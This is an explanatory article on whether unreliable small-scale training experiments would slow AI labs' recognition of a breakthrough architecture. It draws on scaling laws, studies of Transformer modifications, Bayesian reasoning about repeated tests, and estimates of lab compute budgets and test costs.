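# Whether unreliable small-scale tests would delay recognition of a breakthrough AI architecture

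## How new AI architectures are tested, and what would count as a breakthrough

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. A computer adjusts a network's internal numbers, called parameters, step by step until the network does its task well. Engineers choose beforehand which operations the network performs and how they connect, and this design is called its architecture. The number of parameters and the training data are separate choices. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the Transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its main predecessor for language tasks, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer compares each word directly with the words before it, an operation called attention.

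The companies that train the largest models, called labs, constantly look for better designs. They try new ones in small, cheap training runs before risking a large one, and most of the gains vanish or change when the runs get bigger. People who study AI progress disagree about whether this would delay recognition of a very large improvement, and the answer affects how much warning the world would get.

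### How researchers judge a design

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared variants of the Transformer by training networks of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, using roughly 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP per run. A frontier run is one about as large as the largest of its time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

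A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss measures how bad the predictions are. Researchers compute the loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200 for the right token, and a loss of 2.3 to about 1 in 10. Users care more about a benchmark score, the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed exam, such as a set of school science questions.

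Loss and benchmark scores usually move together, but not always. Zhao and colleagues' baseline, a standard design, averaged 48% across twelve benchmarks. A variant with a different formula for weighting words in the attention step had a loss only 2.4% higher but scored 16 points lower. A lab that compared designs by loss alone would have rated the two almost equally.

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and researchers describe that fall with a formula called a scaling law. A common form is L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used a floor of 1.9 and measured an α of about 0.093 for small Transformers. With those values, ten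 times more compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses hypothetical figures to illustrate how performance rises with training cost. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

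### Why labs test small

Each 1.2-billion-parameter run by Zhao and colleagues used eight chips for about 16 hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for the Nvidia chips common in Chinese labs. At that price, each run costs $200 to $400. The Grok 4 run used about three million times as much compute. A lab with a large budget can afford much larger tests, but even if each used a thousandth of a frontier run's compute, the lab could test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-size run.

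Researchers test a candidate design on a test ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size. They first train the old and new designs on the same data with the same compute and compare the results. If the new design wins, they repeat the comparison at larger sizes, where they can also fit a scaling law to the series and extrapolate from it. Epoch AI notes that the experimental runs that prepare for a final one are often called "derisking runs". Labs include the intermediate sizes because a gain found at one scale or in one setting may not appear in another, a problem called non-transfer. Most of the variants that Zhao and colleagues tried gave no reliable improvement.

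Experiments clearly take up a large part of AI companies' research budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest also covered synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so not all of it went to testing designs.

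### Compute-equivalent gain

A two-point rise on one benchmark and a 1% fall in loss are hard to compare, so researchers convert both into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain for techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The same calculation works for architectures:

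1. Train the old design with compute C and record its performance.
2. Train the new design with the same compute C and record its performance, which should be better.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old design would need to match the new one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the answer is 2, the new design matches the old one's performance with half the compute. On Amodei's illustrative curve, a model that solves 40% of the coding tasks would then cost $5 million instead of $10 million, and with a gain of 10 it would cost $1 million. A lab can also keep its budget fixed and use the gain to build a better model. Amodei writes that companies do this because a more capable system is worth so much to them. The table is based on a straight-line version of the curve, in which each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

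| Training cost | Old design | 2x gain | 10x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 26% | 40% |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% | 80% |

According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds such gains, with small ones of about 1.2x appearing frequently, medium ones of about 2x sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x "every once in a while". These are an executive's round numbers, and he doesn't list the discoveries behind them. They also cover more than architecture, since Amodei includes better ways of running a model on its hardware.

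*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, argues that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer, have probably added up to less than 10x. Its author, who admits to having no experience training language models, suspects that Amodei's accounting credits some hardware progress to algorithms. Still, both accounts are compatible with the view that a single architecture change worth 10x would be exceptional.

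A tenfold gain in compute efficiency is therefore a sensible threshold for a breakthrough. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years. At that pace, the whole field needed more than four years to gain a factor of ten. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates the Transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale, which meets the threshold.

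The words "at large scale" matter because the gain can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of compute. When they compared small Transformers with LSTMs, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. They also raise the possibility that a design could do worse than its rival in small runs and better in large ones. The scale at which such a design matches its rival is its crossover.

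### When a design works, when a lab trusts it, when a lab uses it

People discussing how quickly labs adopt new architectures often conflate three dates: when someone first has a working version, when a lab trusts it enough to decide to use it in a frontier run, and when that run begins. The recognition delay is the time between the first two.

Suppose researchers get a design working in January and win approval for it in July. The frontier run starts in October, and the finished model goes on sale the following April. The recognition delay is six months, from January to July. Someone who counts from the experiment to the product gets fifteen months, and someone who knows only about the product may think the design appeared suddenly. Part of the extra nine months would be needed even if nobody doubted the design. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a round figure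 for a new training run even when a lab already knows what to build.

It can also be hard to say when a design "first works". Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory the attention step needs, dates from 2019. Josephson recounts that its early tests used mainly small models, for which memory was no great concern, so the benefit was hard to see. Later and larger models, including Google's PaLM, used it. The method ran correctly in 2019, but people may not have been able to tell then that it was valuable. The length of a delay therefore depends on whether it is counted from when the method first ran correctly or from when its value could first have been known.

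AI labs can also recognize a breakthrough before the public does. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, and about a month later it released R1, which was built on V3. R1 caused the sensation, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. According to Amodei, V3 was the real innovation, and Anthropic noticed it when it came out. Insiders were a month ahead of the public in this case, even though anyone could examine V3. A lab that keeps a design to itself can be ahead for much longer, and outsiders may not learn that an approach works until a product appears. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several other labs had their own within months, according to Epoch AI. The published record can therefore show when the public learned of a design, but the lab may have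 decided on it well before then.

### Why the timing matters

More capable models normally require more chips, which take time to make, install and power. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A new architecture can improve capabilities without that wait because it runs in existing data centres.

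Those data centres hold a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for the compute OpenAI alone had the use of at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. One million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. If a lab with that much hardware adopted a design with a 10x gain, the result could be a capability jump, meaning a rise in what the best AI systems can do that is well above the recent trend. The size of the jump would depend on how the design reaches the frontier.

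A sudden jump in capabilities is dangerous mainly because safety work does not speed up to match it. Evaluators need time to find out what a new model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intended, and governments are slower still. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In an earlier essay, from June 2026, Amodei worried that early policy measures were at least a year out of step with the technology. *We Must Pace the Frontier* is mainly about AI that helps to build its own successors, but its argument about pace applies to a sudden gain from any source, including a new architecture. A design that multiplied the value of existing chips would leave less time for safety work than growth in the number of chips does.

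*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts that a different kind of AI will one day replace today's language models and will need very little compute. For that reason, it also predicts a sudden rise to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

### Three views of how a breakthrough would arrive

People who hold the gradual view think that unreliable small tests make labs slow to trust any new design, however good. They expect labs to gain confidence in a breakthrough gradually, as each run adds evidence that it works, so its effects on capabilities would be spread over years.

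Others expect a well-funded lab to recognise a breakthrough within months of its first working version, because such labs run many experiments, some of them large, and can extrapolate from the results. On this view, unreliable small tests would cause little delay.

Another view is that labs could miss a breakthrough, because a design whose advantage appears only in large runs might fail small tests and go unused for years. Once someone trained it at a large enough scale, labs would adopt it all at once, with far more compute than they had when they first rejected it.

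## The case that unreliable small tests slow adoption

The gradual view rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Most of the gains that researchers find in small training runs are false, because they come from chance or fail to transfer.
2. Labs know this from experience, so they doubt every new result, including the correct ones.
3. They therefore want to see a gain several times, at increasing scale, before they risk a frontier run on it.
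4. A breakthrough therefore enters use in visible stages.

Few people have made the whole argument in writing. Forecasters who expect gradual progress sometimes mention in passing that small-scale testing should make progress smoother, and some add that labs start large runs only occasionally, which could make it less smooth. But parts of the argument have better sources. Researchers at Google and Tencent have measured how often proposed improvements fail. The idea that a new kind of AI would blend into existing trends appears in a reply to *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, an essay that argues for a sudden rise.

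### Most proposed improvements fail a fair comparison

By 2021 researchers had published dozens of changes to the Transformer, yet the most widely used models contained few of them. Narang, Fedus and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt more than 40 variants in a single codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters, using the same data and nearly always the same training settings, such as the learning rate. Most variants gave no meaningful improvement, although the papers that introduced them had reported gains.

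The variants that did help were mostly minor changes, designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly, or designs invented in that same codebase. The link to the codebase is worrying because it suggests that a gain can depend on software details that nobody considers part of the design. Narang and colleagues checked their implementations for mistakes by writing to the creators of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the implementation was correct.

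They also checked whether better settings could rescue a failed design, the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two beat the first attempt. The best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

The same comparison also found real improvements. SwiGLU, which changes a formula inside each layer, had a loss of 2.127 at the point where the baseline had 2.182, while repeated baseline runs varied by only about 0.005. SwiGLU is now standard, as is a simpler way of rescaling the network's internal values that also did well. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are also standard. According to the blog post *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), they have allowed models to grow to around 10 trillion parameters. A lab that trusted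 this one small comparison would have dropped most of the ideas but kept several of the best.

### A stricter comparison in 2026

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a standard baseline, all at 1.2 billion parameters. They began by measuring the noise floor. Training starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models. Three baseline runs scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53% across the twelve benchmarks. The average was 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. They then measured each modification in units of that spread:

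z = (score of the modified design − 48.29) / 0.21

A z-score above 2 or below −2 counted as a difference from the baseline. By this standard, six modifications helped, six hurt, and seven were indistinguishable from the baseline.

Some of the six successes could still have been luck. A useless modification has about a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. If all 19 modifications were useless and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one crossing it would be 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, so each modification has to meet a threshold of about 0.26% instead of 5%.

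Two gains survived the correction. Softpick, which sets the weaker weights in the attention step to zero, added 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its internal values, added 0.7. Both gains are small compared with the 1.6 points added by raising the baseline from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues then trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters with three different seeds, and every run broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. They attribute the failures to a known weakness of rescaling values after a layer's main computation, which lets the values spread out as a network gets deeper. The larger network had 28 layers and the smaller one 24. Only one of 19 modifications had therefore passed both the corrected test and the move to a larger size.

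### The direction of a gain held up better than its size

The larger runs also produced evidence against the gradual view. Besides HybridNorm, Zhao and colleagues retrained seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, and all seven scored above it again at 3 billion. Two modifications that had done badly in the small runs also did badly in the large ones. The table shows how many percentage points each promising candidate gained over the baseline.

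| Modification | Gain at 1.2 billion | Gain at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | 0.67 | failed to train |
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ReLU² | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | 0.23 | 1.18 |

The ranking changed a great deal at larger scale. Softpick, which had the largest gain in the small runs, fell to sixth. The combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU came first, though its gain in the small runs was within the noise. Seven designs are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated, but the small runs were little help in picking the best design.

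The gradual view depends on the claim that small tests can't reliably identify the useful ideas, and not just on the claim that most ideas are useless. A lab with a reliable test could reject a thousand bad ideas and still recognise a good one quickly. Both comparisons strongly support the claim that most ideas are useless. There is much less support for the claim that small tests are unreliable, since a test that gets the direction right for seven candidates out of eight is quite informative.

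This result calls for caution because all seven gains at 3 billion parameters are measured against a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are too large. It would have to be low by more than four of the standard deviations measured at 1.2 billion parameters to reverse even the smallest gain, so the signs are probably right, but nobody measured the spread at the larger size. Most modifications also had only one run at each size. The noise floor comes from three runs, and the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether the seed also changed the order of the training data. If it didn't, the true spread could be wider.

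The test was also limited by its fixed recipe. Zhao and colleagues kept the same hyperparameters throughout, because tuning each design separately can favour whichever one is tuned most carefully, but a design that needs different settings will then look worse than it is. Some of the rejected designs, including Attention Residuals, had shown gains in much larger networks when their creators tested them. The step from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters also multiplied compute by only about 2.5, and a lab deciding on a frontier run has to extrapolate much further.

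### How much doubt another test removes

Suppose a lab accepts that most ideas are bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence it should have in a design that passes a test. The answer depends on three numbers:

- the share of ideas that are good, here 5%, close to the one in 19 that passed both of the filters above
- the chance that a good idea passes, called the test's power, here 80%
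- the chance that a useless idea passes, here 5%

Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good and 950 are useless. The first test passes 40 of the good ones and about 47 of the useless ones, so an idea that passes has a 46% chance of being good, and the lab is right to doubt it. The lab then runs a second, independent test on the survivors, which passes 32 good ideas and two or three useless ones. An idea that passes both tests has a 93% chance of being good, and passing a third raises that above 99%.

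The calculation is simpler with odds, the chance that a design is good divided by the chance that it isn't. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, so after n passes:

odds = (1/19) × 16^n

Because every pass multiplies the odds, even a very sceptical lab changes its mind quickly.

| Share of ideas that are good | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 99.5% |
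| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 80% |

A lab that expected only one idea in a thousand to be good would be 98% confident in an idea after it passed a fourth test. In the 2026 comparison, even a 3-billion-parameter run took only about three days. Tests nearer the frontier take longer and compete with other projects for chips, but even if each one took a month, this kind of doubt would delay recognition by only a few months.

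The compute each test requires may matter more than the number of tests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that confirming an innovation at scale may often take much more compute than the first experiments did, and that only some of the papers it catalogued include such a confirmation. A university group might never have enough compute for one, while a large lab already has a series of progressively larger tests and a budget for running them.

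Repeated testing also discards good ideas, which the confidence figures don't show. In this example, each test rejects a fifth of the good ideas that reach it, so only about 26 of the original 50 good ideas remain after three tests. An idea that fails its first test has about a 1% chance of being good, so a busy lab has little reason to retest it. Stricter labs therefore get fewer false positives but more false negatives. The 80% pass rate for good ideas applies to ordinary improvements, though, and a tenfold gain should be much easier to detect if it appears at small scale at all.

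### Tests that share the same error

The rise from 46% to 93% assumes that the second test is independent of the first. Suppose instead that half of the useless ideas that pass the first test do so because of a flaw in the setup, and that every later test has the same flaw. After two passes, the lab should be only 56% confident that the idea works. A third pass in the same setup lowers that to about 52%, because the useless ideas that benefit from the flaw always pass, while a few more good ideas fail by chance. Further tests of the same kind don't help, so a lab that knows this has a reason to stay doubtful for a long time.

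Shared errors of this kind do occur. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) describes one design that beat another at 30 successive checkpoints during training. All 30 results came from a single pair of runs with the same seed, so they were not independent confirmations. Runs with other seeds showed that the first design had done unusually well on the original seed and the second unusually badly. The paper concluded that the lead came from that pair of runs and not from the architecture.

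Poor tuning can also mislead a team repeatedly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's parameters during training, and found that most of the claimed gains over the standard optimizer vanished once each was properly tuned. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as the standard one. The paper tested optimizers rather than architectures, but a team that keeps comparing new architectures with the same badly tuned baseline would make the same mistake.

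The choice of metric matters too. Sigmoid attention was the variant in the 2026 comparison with a good loss but poor benchmark scores. On a benchmark for predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. Researchers looking only at loss would have missed that failure no matter how many times they repeated the experiment.

A lab can avoid most of these errors with little extra work by varying the conditions between tests. Narang and colleagues recommend trying a design in several unrelated codebases and on varied tasks, and Zhao and colleagues add several random seeds and a check at a second scale. These checks don't take years if a lab plans them from the start.

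Errors that come from the scale itself are harder to avoid. QK-Norm rescales the quantities that the attention step compares, because in large networks these comparisons can produce extreme values that make training unstable. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* reports that QK-Norm has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for stable training in large ones. A team could test it at small scale with ten seeds and two codebases and still underrate it. A team could also overrate a design this way. HybridNorm broke at 3 billion parameters, but more runs at 1.2 billion might only have strengthened the case for it.

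*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. An AI agent chose training settings for a small image classifier, then moved to a larger classifier and a harder benchmark. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the first phase and raised it by 0.77 in the second. The agent kept its earlier settings and rechecked them only when a person told it to. Either the larger network or the harder benchmark could have caused the reversal, but the result shows why a careful lab would want new evidence at each stage.

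### Why researchers distrust small runs, and whether they should

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper from Meta and New York University, Lourie, Cho and colleagues write that many researchers now believe conclusions from small models will not transfer. That is good evidence for the second step of the gradual argument. Lourie and colleagues also think the belief is largely mistaken, and blame it on poor tuning.

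Lourie and colleagues' explanation is that small models are unusually sensitive to their hyperparameters. In a random search, only 7.9% of settings came close to the best result for a model of 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one of 134 million. A researcher who tries a handful of settings at the smaller size will probably miss the good ones. When they tried 4 settings per model size, Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. The extra runs take little compute because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip.

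They tested their method on an old dispute, probably the best example of doubt lasting for years. The original Transformer of 2017 rescaled its internal values after each main computation, which made training easy to destabilise. In 2018 two researchers moved the rescaling before each computation. A 2019 study found the new arrangement better in most settings, but the old one better for translation with plenty of training data. A theoretical analysis settled the matter in favour of the new arrangement in 2020, nearly three years after the Transformer appeared.

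Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about 1,500 runs of models with at most 134 million parameters. Together, these used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. This suggests that better experiments could have ended the dispute much sooner.

The demonstration has weaknesses. The answer was already known, and one way of extrapolating the results predicted that the old arrangement would win at scales beyond those tested. Lourie and colleagues judge designs by loss, arguing that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, but sigmoid attention is a counterexample. The three years measure how long published research disagreed, and any single lab could have decided earlier.

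If distrust of small tests comes mainly from poor tuning, the resulting delay should shrink as labs improve their methods, and the gradual view would fit past adoption better than future adoption.

### From a cautious lab to a gradual arrival

A lab that takes years to trust a design might still release its benefits all at once. It could test the design at four increasing scales and grow more confident each time, but if the test models stay inside the company, the public would see none of the gain until after the frontier run. The public would see gradual gains only if labs released models from the intermediate stages or adopted the design in part.

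Partial adoption is plausible. The reply to *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement* argues that people will first build a weaker version of any new kind of AI, and may combine it with existing language models, so that it continues the existing trend more or less smoothly. State-space models are an example of such mixing. They replace attention with a memory of fixed size, so long texts take much less computation to process. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* describes how developers now alternate them with attention layers inside one network.

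However, developers keep the attention layers in that mixture because a memory of fixed size can't hold everything in a long text, not because they distrust small tests. A first version can also be weak because nobody has worked out the details yet. Both are reasons to expect gradual progress even if small tests were perfectly reliable.

Labs may also hold back for reasons that have little to do with test results. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that frontier labs "won't risk pursuing" a new paradigm while their current models still improve with scale. If those improvements stopped, the essay predicts a few months of confusion while labs tried proposals they already had, and then renewed progress. It also notes that labs now own the hardware to train a new design at full size quickly. On this account, labs could ignore a design for years because they didn't need it, then train it at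 frontier scale within months once they did.

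## The case that large labs would find out quickly

People who expect fast recognition accept that small tests often mislead. They argue that a large, well-funded lab can settle most doubts about any promising design by training a bigger model with it, which gives a far more reliable answer. They say the lab can do this within months because it already has the chips and the staff.

### How a design moves up the ladder

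Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer are two of the three people who lead Google's work on its Gemini models, and Shazeer is one of the Transformer's inventors. They explained how their teams test ideas to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025). Their account has four stages:

1. A researcher copies a simple codebase, changes the design and compares it with standard baselines. At this size a run should take an hour or two, so that an idea can have its first results within a day. Most ideas end here because they show little or no gain.
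2. Researchers scale up each surviving idea on its own and keep the ones that still look good.
3. They put several survivors into one model and check that the ideas still help when they work together. If the combination disappoints, they try to find out why.
4. The lab adds what is left to the recipe for its next model. Runs at this size are too expensive to repeat, and Shazeer calls them "N = 1 experiments".

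Dean or Shazeer joked that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has a 2% chance of working. Ideas that succeed separately also often fail when combined. Shazeer said this happens "50% of the time", and Dean gave the example of a new way of handling video interfering with a new way of updating the model's parameters, though nobody would expect a connection.

A new architecture probably faces more obstacles at this stage than a minor change. Labs chose the rest of their recipe, from the training settings to the software, to suit the Transformer. A replacement has to work with all of it or be delayed while people rebuild the parts that don't fit.

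Dean recommended testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and then scaling up the promising ones. If he meant a thousandth of the compute, the tests would together use the compute of a hundred frontier runs, which no lab could afford. But he may have meant model size. A model with a thousandth of the parameters, trained on a thousandth of the data, needs only a millionth of the compute, so all 100,000 tests would use a tenth of the compute of one frontier run.

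The Gemini leads described much the same process a year later, in a conversation that The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Many people run small experiments and present the results, and the group suggests combining the promising ones. One limit they mentioned is that everyone draws on the same pool of research compute.

### OpenAI's trial runs before GPT-4.5

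OpenAI staff have talked publicly about preparing GPT-4.5, a very large model released in 2025. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary of that conversation, they worked on the project for about a year before the main training run began, introducing new features in a careful order and studying how the benefit of each changed with scale.

According to *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), a company blog post written with the help of AI, OpenAI started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, and added changes one at a time. It ran several large trials to see whether each change still helped as the models grew. In one of them, six to nine months before the main run, it checked that the model's design and the computing system worked well together.

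A year is longer than the few months that the fast view predicts. But OpenAI was testing many changes and preparing for a new computing cluster at the same time, so doubt about any single design may have accounted for little of that year. The method also works better for testing additions to a stable Transformer, such as a new formula, than for testing an entirely different architecture, which a team can't add one piece at a time.

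The trials also left some uncertainty. Deciphr AI reports that the staff were surprised by how differently parts of their work scaled. If that could happen after a year of preparation, a lab might also misjudge a new architecture after a series of successful tests.

Software faults make large runs harder to interpret. During the GPT-4.5 run, several apparently unrelated problems came from a single bug in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The bug affected a basic function for adding up numbers. When the team voted on likely causes, the true one got the fewest votes. Shazeer told Patel that many faults only make a model slightly worse, so nobody notices them. A lab that tried a new architecture once at large scale and got a poor result might therefore blame the design for a fault in the code.

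### What the tests cost

Suppose a lab's next frontier run uses 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4's training compute. Before committing to a new design, the lab tests it at 10^21, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Together the tests use about 1% as much compute as the frontier run, nearly all of it in the largest test.

The table converts these sizes into time and money, using Denain and Wu's rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and an assumed speed of 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. That speed is about 30% of an H100's maximum, within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for the main stage of training.

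| Compute (FLOP) | Share of frontier run | Chips | Running time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.0001% | 100 | 9 hours | $1,400–2,800 |
| 10^23 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 4 days | $140,000–280,000 |
| 10^25 | 1% | 10,000 | 39 days | $14–28 million |
| 10^27 | 100% | 400,000 | 96 days | $1.4–2.8 billion |

The three tests take about six weeks if the lab runs them one after another. The largest needs 10,000 chips, less than 1% of the chips OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. Comparable runs of the old design would double that share to less than 2%, though a lab will often have those results already. People also need time to tune settings, fix software and wait for free chips. Even if these delays tripled the total time, the design would pass all three tests in a little over four months.

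The tests use so little compute that a lab should run them even on a design it seriously doubts. A tenfold gain would let the lab match its planned 10^27 FLOP frontier run with 10^26 FLOP, saving 90% of the compute. If the tests use 1% of that run's compute, the expected saving exceeds the compute spent on testing whenever the chance of success is above about 1.1%. The lab would also run the largest test only if the two smaller ones had gone well, and those use about 0.01% of the frontier run's compute.

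But many designs compete for the same chips. Suppose a lab gives 1,000 designs the smallest test, 50 the middle one and five the largest. Together, the tests would use 5.6% of the compute of a frontier run, and the five largest would account for almost nine-tenths of that 5.6%. The smallest tests use so little compute that a lab can run one for nearly anybody who asks, but it has to choose carefully which designs get the largest.

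### What labs can afford

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $4.5 billion went on things other than the final training runs of released models. A tenth of that $4.5 billion would pay for 16 to 32 tests of 10^25 FLOP each at the prices in the table. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure includes compute for serving users, but the research budget has very likely grown too.

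Smaller companies can afford few of the largest tests. MiniMax, for example, spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year, which would pay for only five to ten of them even if it bought nothing else. The argument that labs would find out quickly therefore applies only to a handful of very rich labs.

These budgets somewhat overstate how much testing takes place. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because the chips sit idle while people wait, debug and restart failed jobs. A lab that spends nine-tenths of its money outside final runs therefore does less than nine-tenths of its computation there.

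Once one lab has identified a good design, others may be able to skip much of the testing. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from publications, rumours and the behaviour of released models. If so, those companies would be expected to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs than frontier companies do. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

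### Whether large experiments are the bottleneck

If large experiments are scarce and nothing can replace them, a promising design might wait a long time to be tested at scale. Economists have studied the closely related question of whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips. The answer depends on how well more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

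Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used a standard economic formula in which research effort F depends on compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ sets the relative weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough additional labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how much research a lab can do, however many people it hires. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

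The estimate relies on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily substitute compute for labour will buy much more compute per employee. In the baseline model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is therefore about 2.6, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

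Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number of such experiments is

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can predict a frontier result from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. This model gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers can't replace large experiments at all.

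The two models give opposite results because they use different prices for research. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and labs bought far more of it per employee. But frontier runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither number is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the data on research compute are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research to training spending, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The second model also controls for training compute, so headcount is the only part of the compute-to-staff ratio that can still vary, and the estimate describes how hiring responded to prices.

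Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is also very different, with about nine times as much spending outside final runs as on them. The two ratios define research spending differently. Using nine instead of a third for every company and year wouldn't change either estimate of σ, because the regression's constant would absorb the difference. A ratio that changed over time could change both estimates, and nobody outside the labs has the figures to check whether it did.

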